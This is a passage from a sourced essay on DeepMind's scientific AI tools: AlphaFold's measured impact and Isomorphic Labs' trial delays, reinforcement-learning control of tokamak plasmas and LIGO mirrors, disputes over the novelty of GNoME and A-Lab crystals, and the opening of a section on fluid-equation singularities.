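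AlphaFold 2 did poorly on five of the roughly 100 targets. Three were parts of complexes of several proteins, which it had not learned to predict. Researchers had measured the other two with nuclear magnetic resonance instead of X-rays, so either the measurements were less accurate or the system was biased towards crystal structures.

Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem may have been too hard for the human mind, and that AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because its training removed human bias. That can only be part of the explanation, because AlphaFold 2's designers built in much human knowledge about geometry and evolution, such as the comparison of triangles. Jumper and colleagues credit this knowledge for how much the network learned from limited data. People had not managed to write down how to get from those principles to a protein's shape.

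### What 200 million structures changed

In July 2021, DeepMind released the method and predictions for nearly every human protein. By 2022, its free database held more than 200 million structures. More than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used it, according to Isomorphic Labs. Drug Discovery News describes access as the biggest practical benefit, because researchers can now look at possible drug targets whose structures nobody had measured.

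It is harder to say how much AlphaFold sped up biology. The most favourable study is by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), an innovation policy research group. It analysed 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and linked about 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, directly or indirectly. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted the study's finding that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Research linked to AlphaFold 2 was also twice as likely as typical structural biology research to be cited in a clinical article. The study was commissioned, and the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges support from Google DeepMind.

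Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which experimenters determine structures had hardly changed across the field. NBER's summary of the study, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, reports little sign that experimenters had moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, as they should have if AI had replaced laboratory work on the easier ones. They did change how they worked. For proteins without a measured relative, the share of X-ray structures that researchers solved from a starting guess rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the period, more than half of such structures used a guess from AlphaFold, much as Lupas's laboratory had done in 2020.

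Both findings could be correct. Users might produce more novel structures and fewer variants of familiar ones, leaving the total unchanged. Energetic laboratories may also adopt new tools sooner, so the 40% may partly reflect who uses AlphaFold 2 rather than its effect on their work. According to the blog post *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the Innovation Growth Lab matched similar researchers and compared how their output changed over time. That removes some of the bias, but it can't correct for unrecorded differences such as ambition. Hill and Stein's figure is the better guide to whether AI sped up structural biology as a whole, but it counts only measured structures, so it misses the months of work saved when a biologist looks up a prediction and never needs an experiment.

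### What AlphaFold 2 left open

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without explaining how the protein folds. Its blocks don't arrive at a shape in the order in which a real chain folds, and Bouatta and colleagues compare the system to a powerful new experimental technique, which gives an answer without a theory that explains it. Lupas and colleagues think such objections are semantic, because the stated problem was to get from sequence to structure. They are right for a biologist who needs the structure, but a physicist who wants a theory would need more.

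AlphaFold's predictions are also static, whereas many proteins change shape when they meet another molecule or when conditions in the cell change, and some have no fixed shape at all. Lupas and colleagues listed these movements, the path a protein takes as it folds, and how it recognizes binding partners as outside AlphaFold 2's scope. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria have since developed a way to guide AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data.

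AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, the category that includes most pills. Drug researchers could use it to see how a candidate medicine might attach to its target, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes. But later tests showed that its predictions could be less accurate for combinations unlike those in its training data, and new drugs often involve such combinations.

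### Isomorphic Labs and its missing trial

Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop medicines using AlphaFold. The company works on drugs for companies such as Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and designs its own, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. Fortune (2025) reported that Isomorphic aims to license its own drugs to other companies after early trials.

When Isomorphic presented its drug design engine, IsoDDE, in February 2026, it wrote that knowing the structures of molecules, which AlphaFold predicts, "was not sufficient" for discovering drugs on a computer. A molecule may fit its target and still bind too weakly to have any effect. IsoDDE therefore also estimates binding strength, and Isomorphic reported that it does so more accurately than the best physics-based methods, at a fraction of the time and cost. The engine can also use a protein's amino acid sequence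 alone to find places where a drug could attach, including some that are hidden until the drug arrives.

IsoDDE also predicted structures better than AlphaFold 3. On the hardest part of a test of unfamiliar combinations of proteins and small molecules, it was more than twice as accurate. It produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets. These are large gains in less than two years, and they are in the generalisation that AlphaFold 3 lacked. But the predictions describe how molecules interact, which is little guide to whether a patient will get better.

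In May 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that it had raised $2.1 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Six months later it raised another $5 billion, bringing its total since 2025 to $7.7 billion.

The first human trial has taken longer. In 2025, Hassabis said that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved this to the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, which comes before human testing, according to Quartz (2026). By November he would not give a new date. He said that the company had more than 20 programmes under way, that its submissions to regulators were on track, and that it would have more to announce in 2027, according to Dina's *Isomorphic Labs raises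 $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (2026). In its announcement of the $5 billion, the company wrote of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials".

As of early December 2026, Isomorphic had announced no human trial. A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development and doesn't show that the technology has failed. The delay is still relevant to judging Hassabis's forecasts, because he was too optimistic about when a company he runs would reach a step that involved no AGI.

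### The years from prediction to patient

Other AI drugs are further along. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026, the first patient received it in a Phase 3 trial, the last and largest stage of testing before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the company called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Patients outside trials might therefore get rentosertib between late 2029 and late 2030, around or after the date by which Hassabis expects AGI.

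Zasocitinib is closer still, with a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) due in early 2027. It is less clearly an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. By October 2026, the FDA had not yet fully approved any medicine that AI had found or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Some earlier candidates have failed.

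The tracker also gives the FDA's figures for an ordinary drug. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. It lasts up to two years, and about 33% move on. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years, and 25% to 30% move on. The share of drugs that get through all three is therefore:

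0.70 × 0.33 × (0.25 to 0.30) ≈ 6% to 7%

If all 20 of Isomorphic's programmes entered trials and did no better than average, one or two would succeed. The trial phases take roughly two to seven years in total, not counting the gaps between them or the FDA's review. On these figures, a hypothetical Isomorphic drug that starts trials in 2027 would have the following timeline.

| Date | Step | Years since CASP14 |
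|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | AlphaFold 2 wins CASP14 | 0 |
| July 2021 | DeepMind releases the method and the human proteins | Under 1 |
| 2022 | The database passes 200 million structures | About 2 |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 adds DNA, RNA and small molecules | 3.5 |
| February 2026 | Isomorphic presents IsoDDE | 5 |
| November 2026 | More than 20 programmes, none known to be in human trials | 6 |
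| 2027 | First human trial, if submissions stay on track | 6 to 7 |
| 2029 to 2034 | End of Phase 3, if the drug passes every stage | 9 to 14 |

Biologists had the structures within two years, but everything after that has taken much longer. AGI would not remove most of the delay. Suppose Hassabis is right, AGI arrives at the end of 2028, and it designs an excellent drug on its first day. Even if the drug could enter trials immediately, Phase 3 would end between late 2030 and late 2035, based on the same figures. Regulators could accept smaller or shorter trials if AI predictions became reliable enough, but ordinary trials would first have to show that they were.

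Drug trials need many patients as well as time, and a better molecule helps only if those patients can be found. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic wants a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". If 200 drugs entered trials each year and passed at the usual rates, about 46 would reach Phase 3, and the Phase 3 trials would need between 14,000 and 140,000 new patients a year.

Laboratory work also limited the pace of progress before AlphaFold 2. The model could learn only because experimenters had spent decades measuring proteins and depositing the results in a public archive, work that Lupas and colleagues estimate cost governments many billions of dollars. Most sciences have no comparable archive, so AlphaFold's speed is a poor guide to what AI will do in a field where the measurements have yet to begin.

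AlphaFold changed structural biology without AGI, and specialised systems may well have solved many of the other problems best suited to AI by the time AGI arrives.

AGI might help more with choosing what a drug should do than with designing the molecule. If AI designed molecules so well that all of them passed Phase 1, and later pass rates stayed the same, the share passing all three phases would rise only from 6–7% to 8–10%. Most of the remaining failures come in Phases 2 and 3, where a drug can bind to its target as intended and still not help, because blocking that target does little for the disease. Avoiding such failures requires a correct hypothesis about what causes the disease, which AlphaFold does not supply. Isomorphic plans to spend part of its new funding on understanding the biology of disease.

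## DeepMind's tools for fusion, gravitational-wave detection and new materials

Hassabis hopes to apply AGI to physics. AlphaFold is a biology tool, but Google DeepMind has also built specialised systems for the physical sciences, which provide some record of what AI does there before AGI. The lab's controllers have shaped the plasma in a fusion machine and steadied mirrors at a gravitational-wave observatory. Its search for new crystals produced hundreds of thousands of candidates, which led to a long dispute over how many are really new.

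### A neural network for the magnets of a tokamak

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, into heavier ones and releases energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes a tokamak as a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel surrounded by magnetic coils. The fuel inside has to be over 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. No solid container can hold it, so the magnetic field keeps it away from the walls.

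The plasma doesn't stay in place by itself. Tall, narrow plasmas tend to perform better than round ones, but they drift up or down, and the drift grows unless the coils counter it within a fraction of a second. Engineers normally work out the plasma's shape from sensor readings and correct it with controllers based on simplified, linear models. Each new shape takes a lot of design work.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues, including Hassabis, replaced most of this with one neural network. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward depended on how closely the plasma matched the shape, position and electric current the researchers specified. They trained the network in a simulator, because experiments on a real tokamak last only seconds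 and failures can damage it. They then connected it to the TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne.

The network took in 90 measurements of the plasma and adjusted the coils in response, according to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022). It produced conventional and elongated plasmas, a D-shaped plasma with the D reversed, a "snowflake" that spreads the exhaust heat over more of the wall, and two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The conference abstract of *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* calls this the first use of reinforcement learning for feedback control on a tokamak.

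The physicists mainly gained convenience. They could specify the plasma they wanted and let the network find the voltages, which makes unusual shapes easier to try. The experiments did not bring the TCV closer to producing net energy, which was never their purpose.

A year later, DeepMind and the TCV team acknowledged in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) that the method still had "significant drawbacks" compared with traditional control. They made it more accurate, reduced the error that remained after the plasma settled, and shortened the training needed for each new task. Other groups then adopted the idea. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the first use of deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, a mid-size American tokamak. The controllers reached their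 targets on the first attempt without extra tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related work for tokamaks in China and South Korea, some of it only in simulation.

*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) demonstrates precise plasma shaping on the TCV without reinforcement learning, using a neural network and a different control method. The paper treats both methods as approximations to the same underlying control problem. DeepMind achieved this kind of control first, but fusion plants may end up using a different method.

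### Preparing for SPARC

The next test is SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts. Its builder is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. CFS wants SPARC to reach Q > 1, where

Q = fusion power produced / heating power needed to sustain the plasma

So far only the National Ignition Facility in California has passed this threshold, and it uses lasers instead of magnets. A power plant would need a Q well above 1, because it also loses energy running its equipment and turning heat into electricity.

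Google DeepMind and CFS announced a partnership in October 2025, formalising joint work that had begun four years earlier, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three tasks, the first of which is simulation. TORAX, a free program that DeepMind released in 2024, calculates how heat, electric current and matter move through the core of a plasma. CFS can use it to run millions of virtual experiments before switching on the real machine.

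The second task is choosing how to run each pulse. Operators have to decide the coil currents, fuel injection and heating, and how each should change over time. The partners use TORAX to score possible pulses, and search among them with reinforcement learning or with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite computer programs repeatedly and keeps the best versions. They can search for the pulse with the most fusion power, or for one that will still work if the machine behaves slightly differently from the simulation.

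The third is controlling the heat that leaves the plasma. At full power, SPARC will concentrate immense heat on a small area of the wall. Magnets could sweep the hot spot back and forth, and DeepMind is investigating whether a trained controller can spread the heat better.

Devon Battaglia, a manager at CFS, says TORAX has saved the company "countless hours" in setting up simulations. But the pulses and the heat control remain untested on SPARC. In October 2025, Axios reported that CFS expected to turn the machine on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. At the end of August 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) still put the start of operations "in coming months", with Q > 1 to follow after a series of gentler pulses.

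Shankland, who works for CFS, gives five reasons to expect success, including decades of tokamak research, a conservative design and powerful new magnets that have passed their tests. The list includes computer models but not AI, which seems about right. If SPARC works, it will be mostly because of the magnets, though AI may have helped CFS reach its best pulses sooner.

Google also has a financial interest in the project. It has invested in CFS and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the company's first commercial plant, planned for Virginia, according to World Nuclear News' *Google signs up for power from future fusion plant*. CFS raised another $1 billion in August 2026, World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports.

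### How LIGO's mirror controls add noise

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time, and the strongest come from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, detects them by bouncing laser light between mirrors along two perpendicular arms and comparing the distances. Even the strongest signals are equivalent to only about 10^−19 metres of mirror movement, according to Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*. Tides in the Earth and seismic vibration cause disturbances about 13 orders of magnitude larger, or roughly a thousandth of a millimetre.

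LIGO's engineers hang the mirrors from a series of pendulums, which block most of the shaking above 10 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Below about 3 Hz the pendulums aren't enough, so a feedback controller measures the angle of the mirrors and twists their suspensions to correct it. Laser light makes this harder, because the 300 to 500 kilowatts pushing on the mirrors make some of their tilting motions unstable.

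The controller adds noise because its sensors are accurate only at some frequencies. Below a few hertz, they measure the angle well, but between 10 and 30 Hz the mirrors barely move and the sensors' own noise is orders of magnitude larger than the true motion. A controller that responds to those readings shakes the mirrors and drowns out gravitational waves at the same frequencies. Engineers can make the controller gentler, but then it may fail to hold the mirrors steady against the slow disturbances. Mathematical limits restrict how well any linear controller can both hold the mirrors steady and avoid adding noise. Buchli and colleagues write that progress with traditional methods had plateaued.

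### Deep Loop Shaping

The team, from Google DeepMind, LIGO and Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute, again used reinforcement learning to train a neural network. They measured how the mirrors respond to the controls, built a simulator from the measurements and trained the network in it. They varied the strength of the seismic noise and the details of the instability from run to run so that the network would not depend on one set of conditions.

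The new part was the reward. Engineers describe a good controller by how it behaves at each frequency, while reinforcement learning usually rewards events at particular moments. Buchli and colleagues passed the simulated signals through three filters. One checked that the mirrors stayed aligned at low frequencies, one checked that the controller did little between 8 and 30 Hz, and one looked for unwanted effects above 40 Hz. Each gave a score from 0 to 1, and the reward was the product:

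reward = alignment score × score for 8–30 Hz × score above 40 Hz

Multiplying scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 gives a reward of 0.081, whereas averaging them would give 0.63. The network therefore can't use excellent alignment to make up for a noisy band.

The researchers tried the finished network at LIGO's observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, without any further training on the real mirrors. It took over the hardest angular control, which governs a tilting motion shared by the two arms. The network kept the mirrors under control in a test of more than ten minutes on 5 December 2024 and in earlier tests, for a total of well over an hour. The noise from this controller fell by a factor of more than 30 in the 10–30 Hz band, and by up to 100 in parts of it. This brought the noise below the limit set by quantum back-action, the disturbance that light causes when it hits the mirrors.

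Conventional optimisation produced linear controllers that had about as little noise in simulation as the neural network trained with reinforcement learning. But those controllers reacted too aggressively, and their instability made them unfit for a real observatory. The neural network's noise varied somewhat over time, but the researchers judged its overall benefit for detecting signals to be clear.

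#### What LIGO might see

A thirtyfold cut in one source of noise doesn't make the observatory 30 times more sensitive. Independent sources of noise add as squares, so the largest ones dominate. Suppose that, in some frequency band, control noise has a strength of 3 and everything else has a strength of 4:

- before: √(3² + 4²) = 5
- after a thirtyfold cut in control noise: √(0.1² + 4²) ≈ 4.0

In this illustration, the total falls by 20%. LIGO could then detect a signal in that band from 25% farther away, and the volume of space within reach would grow by a factor of 1.25³, or nearly 2. A modest drop in total noise can therefore be valuable, but replacing a single controller isn't enough, because all the other controls would still add noise. Buchli and colleagues expect better sensitivity if LIGO applies the method more widely.

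The 10–30 Hz band matters because heavy black holes orbit each other slowly. Two black holes with a total mass of M Suns reach the end of their last stable orbit when their gravitational waves have a frequency of roughly

f ≈ 4,400 Hz / M

if they aren't spinning and are fairly close to Earth. For a total of 60 Suns that is about 73 Hz, well inside the range where LIGO works best. For 300 Suns it is about 15 Hz. Better sensitivity there would let astronomers study more mergers of intermediate-mass black holes, which are heavier than those left by ordinary stars but far lighter than the giants in the centres of galaxies. It would also reveal more about the shape of black hole orbits. Orbits become rounder as they shrink, so a stretched orbit is easier to recognise early, at low frequencies, and it can be a clue to how the pair came together.

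Detecting lower frequencies would also give earlier warning of collisions between neutron stars, the dense remains of some exploded stars. The time left before a collision is proportional to f^(−8/3), where f is the gravitational-wave frequency, so a pair at 10 Hz has about 19 times as long left as the same pair at 30 Hz. Buchli and colleagues write more cautiously that the warning time could double, since a faint early signal needs time to stand out from the noise. Even that would give astronomers longer to turn their telescopes and watch the collision as it happened.

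### When is a new crystal stable?

Materials scientists want new compounds for batteries, solar cells and electronics, but making and testing them is slow. The main database of known inorganic crystals, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), has only about 200,000 entries, some of them duplicates. A computer can generate candidate crystals much faster, but it must also predict which ones would be stable.

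The usual guide to a compound's stability is its formation energy, which is the compound's energy minus that of its pure elements, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. If it is negative, the compound has less energy than the separate elements. But a stable compound must also have less energy than every mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms.

Suppose that A and B are elements, with a formation energy of 0 by definition, and that chemists know one compound, AB, at −0.60 eV per atom. Somebody proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of

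(2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.60)) / 4 = −0.30 eV per atom

Any crystal of A₃B therefore has to beat −0.30.

| Proposed crystal of A₃B | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.25 | Unstable, because a mixture of A and AB has less energy |
| Second | −0.35 | Stable, if nothing better turns up |
| Third | −0.40 | Stable, and it displaces the second |

The convex hull is the line that joins the lowest points from below on a graph of energy against composition. Compounds on the hull are stable, according to the calculation, and those above it can lower their energy by breaking down. The second crystal lies below the old hull but above the new one, because the third crystal moved the hull down.

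This explains why there are two very different counts for GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), which Google DeepMind presented in Nature in November 2023. GNoME's neural networks represent a crystal as a set of atoms linked to their neighbours and estimate its energy. A slower method, density functional theory (DFT), then recalculates the energies of promising candidates using an approximate version of quantum mechanics. The researchers reported 2.2 million structures below the previous hull. After the candidates were also compared with one another, 381,000 new ones remained on the updated hull, for a total of 421,000 stable crystals, according to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026).

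Later releases listed 554,054 structures, partly because DeepMind relaxed the stability cutoff from 0.00005 to 0.001 eV per atom above the hull. Whether a crystal counts as stable also depends on which approximation the DFT calculation uses. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement* compares the approximation used for GNoME with a newer one, and their results sometimes differ.

### How new were GNoME's crystals?

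The paper in Nature called its results "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), looked for compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three.

They picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the database at the time and found a matching structure in the ICSD for each. The GNoME version usually had similar elements substituted in or a less symmetrical arrangement. Some entries were also impractical because of the elements they contained. More than 18,000 contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities, and a further 23,529 contained other highly radioactive elements. Together, these entries made up about 11% of the database.

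Their most serious objection is that GNoME can list one known disordered compound as several "new" ordered ones. In many real crystals, two similar metals share the same positions at random, but GNoME's calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero with every atom in a fixed place. The symmetry statistics are consistent with this. The four most common symmetry types in the GNoME database all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

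*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals, which may not be typical of the whole database. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements found in any ICSD formula from after 1980, but 76.8% had the same proportions as a known compound once the names of the elements were ignored. These results are compatible with Cheetham and Seshadri's observation of new combinations of elements in familiar arrangements. Whether that counts as discovery depends on the elements. Replacing one rare-earth metal with a chemically similar one is trivial, while a less obvious substitution could give a material useful new properties.

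Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound. But they wanted DeepMind to build in more knowledge of chemistry and to describe the results as proposed compounds, since nobody had shown that most of them could be useful.

### A-Lab and the dispute over its discoveries

A prediction that a compound is stable becomes much more convincing when someone makes it. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted compounds quickly. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds, and checked them against DeepMind's calculations.

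For each target, machine-learning models trained on published experiments suggested up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product with X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in characteristic patterns, so software compared the product's pattern with the one expected from the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the failed attempt to choose new ingredients.

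The first recipes for one target, a calcium iron phosphate (CaFe₂P₂O₉), formed intermediate compounds that had only 0.008 eV per atom of energy left to release in becoming the target, so the reaction stalled. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate with 0.077 eV per atom left to release, and the yield rose by about 70%. The system improved the yield of nine targets in this way, including six that its first recipes had failed to produce.

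In its original form, the paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of them was new. They examined all the products, including some partial successes and two that people had helped to make. Among the 36 classed as full successes, they found problems in 35:

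- 18 had X-ray patterns that fitted the claimed structure very poorly
- 24 showed no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version existed
- in 8, the structure used to fit the data was not the one originally predicted
- 3 were correctly identified but already known

Several samples had more than one of these problems.

The case of Mg₃NiO₄ is easy to follow. The prediction had magnesium and nickel in separate, ordered positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21°. The peak was missing. Chemists already knew that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, much as two liquids can, and that the spacing between atoms changes steadily with the mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. The share of nickel oxide is therefore about

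(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The robot had mixed in about one part nickel oxide to three parts magnesium oxide, so an ordinary mixture explains the result. Five other products were probably compounds related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

A rough calculation shows why disorder is so common. An ordered structure can have the lowest energy at absolute zero but be less stable than a disordered one at furnace temperatures. When equal numbers of two metals share positions at random, the many possible arrangements favour disorder by up to kT ln 2 per shared position, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. In MgTi₂NiO₆, another A-Lab target, magnesium and nickel occupy two of every ten positions, so the advantage is up to 0.015 eV per atom, 15 times the margin within which GNoME's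 later releases accepted a crystal as stable.

#### The authors' reply

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) conceded much of the point about novelty. They had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and the paper's title no longer describes the materials as novel. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis.

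The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. This rate doesn't measure discoveries, because the paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and chemists may already know that version. X-rays also can't easily distinguish some ordered crystals from disordered ones when the metals have similar numbers of electrons, as tin and antimony do. The critics were right about novelty. The paper's revised claim that A-Lab made roughly the compounds it was aiming for is more defensible, though it rests largely on one kind of measurement.

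A-Lab's results also show a limit of the convex hull, which chemists can use to judge whether a compound should last once it exists, but not to work out how to make it. Among the 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a compound's calculated stability and whether the robots could make it. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. Of the 17 targets that A-Lab never produced, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow, and people later made two of those by regrinding the powder and heating it further.

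#### What chemists have made since

Progress on making the predicted crystals has been slow. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic materials research, notes that by the time it was published, AI had identified millions of stable structures but experimenters had made only several hundred. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's list with the ICSD and found 17 structures that experimenters had recently made. Its machine-learning model predicted that 347,833 of the 554,054 structures (63%) could be synthesised, but this also needs to be confirmed in the laboratory.

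The robots are improving too. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) presents a version of A-Lab inside a sealed glovebox, for materials that air would spoil. The lab uses language models to reason about experiments on lithium compounds that conduct ions, a property important for batteries, and runs electrical tests as well as X-rays. This partly meets Cheetham and Seshadri's demand for usefulness. But *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) still describes connecting AI design to automated experiments at scale as an open challenge, especially where synthesis needs high temperatures or several steps.

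### Better instruments and new theories

The projects in fusion, gravitational waves and materials suited existing AI because they met Hassabis's three conditions. Each had a simulator or calculation to learn from and a clear score to improve. A network trained in a simulator can find a better way to steer a plasma, but it can't discover errors in the simulator's equations.

Evidence against the equations has to come from the real world. A-Lab provided a small example when it tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and kept getting a simpler compound, LaMnO₃. The calculations had put LaMnO₃ far above the hull, although chemists make it regularly. The researchers blamed the approximations in DFT, which handle some of the electrons in these elements poorly, and nobody had reason to doubt quantum mechanics itself. The algorithm recorded only that its recipes had failed, and people had to work out what the failure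 meant.

Deep Loop Shaping has the closest connection to fundamental physics. More observations of merging black holes would let physicists test general relativity where gravity is very strong, and would provide new data, which Amodei thinks particle physicists lack. The help is limited, though, because quantum gravity's effects should appear at scales far smaller than LIGO is likely to probe.

Better measurements have led to new theories before. In 1900, precise measurements of the radiation from hot objects did not match the formula physicists were using, and Max Planck found one that fitted by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. DeepMind's tools can help with the measurements, but for the kind of physics Hassabis wants from AGI, a machine would also have to find new theories that explain them, as Planck did.

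## AI and the equations of fluid flow

The best-known AI results on a problem from physics concern the equations for moving fluids. Physicists have used these equations since the 19th century without knowing whether they always give sensible answers. In 2025, Google DeepMind found approximate solutions in which the flow breaks down, but only for simplified versions of the equations. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, and then mathematicians working with AI, proved that the full equations can lead to infinite speeds. These theorems are about the equations, and it is much less clear what they imply for real water or air.

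### The Navier–Stokes and Euler equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. For an incompressible fluid, whose density stays constant, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, which depends on place and time. The terms mean:

- ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed point.
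- (u·∇)u is the change that a small parcel of fluid undergoes because it moves to a place where the flow is different. Water entering a narrow stretch of pipe speeds up in this way, even if the flow at each fixed point never changes.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- ν∇²u is friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity. The number ν is the viscosity.
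- f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.
- ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid leaves any region as enters it.

The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without the friction term, so they describe an ideal fluid with no viscosity. Mathematicians often try a method on them first.

### What "blow-up" means

A solution blows up if some quantity, usually the speed, grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians also call this a singularity. A single equation is enough to produce one:

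dx/dt = x²

If x starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t). It equals 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no value at t = 1. The solution of dx/dt = x also grows faster and faster, but it is finite at every moment.

The term (u·∇)u multiplies the velocity by itself, much as x² does, while viscosity opposes the growth. Adding friction to the simple equation gives dx/dt = x² − x. If x starts at 2, it becomes infinite at t ≈ 0.69 instead of t = 0.5. If x starts at 0.5, the friction term is larger than the growth term and x decays toward zero.

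A fluid's limited energy doesn't rule out infinite speed. If a fixed amount of energy squeezes into a region of width ℓ, whose volume is proportional to ℓ³, the speed U has to grow like ℓ^(−3/2) as ℓ shrinks. The strength of the self-multiplying term relative to viscosity is roughly Uℓ/ν, which then grows like ℓ^(−1/2). Shrinking the region's width a hundredfold would make that term ten times stronger relative to viscosity. The hard part is finding out whether a flow can concentrate itself like this.

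In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its Millennium Prize Problems. A mathematician could win by proving that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, or by finding a smooth starting flow and a smooth force that together lead to a breakdown. ("Smooth" means free of jumps and kinks, including in all rates of change.) A breakdown under an outside force would win the prize but leave open whether a flow can break down without one.

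### DeepMind's search for unstable singularities

By 2025, mathematicians had shown that the Euler equations can form a singularity next to a wall. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong numerical evidence in 2013, in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and Hou and Jiajie Chen later proved it with a computer's help. Their proof used the self-similarity of the flow near the singularity, meaning that the flow keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks. Quanta Magazine (2022) explained that mathematicians could therefore study the singularity from an earlier moment by zooming in at the right rate.

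That singularity was stable, so it still forms if the starting flow is slightly different. Mathematicians expected singularities without a wall to be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. An ordinary simulation follows the flow forward in time, so any tiny error pushes it away from an unstable singularity.

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, avoided following the flow through time. The team, from Google DeepMind and several universities, looked for solutions of the form

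velocity, density and so on = (1 − t)^k × Φ(y), where y = x / (1 − t)^(1+λ)

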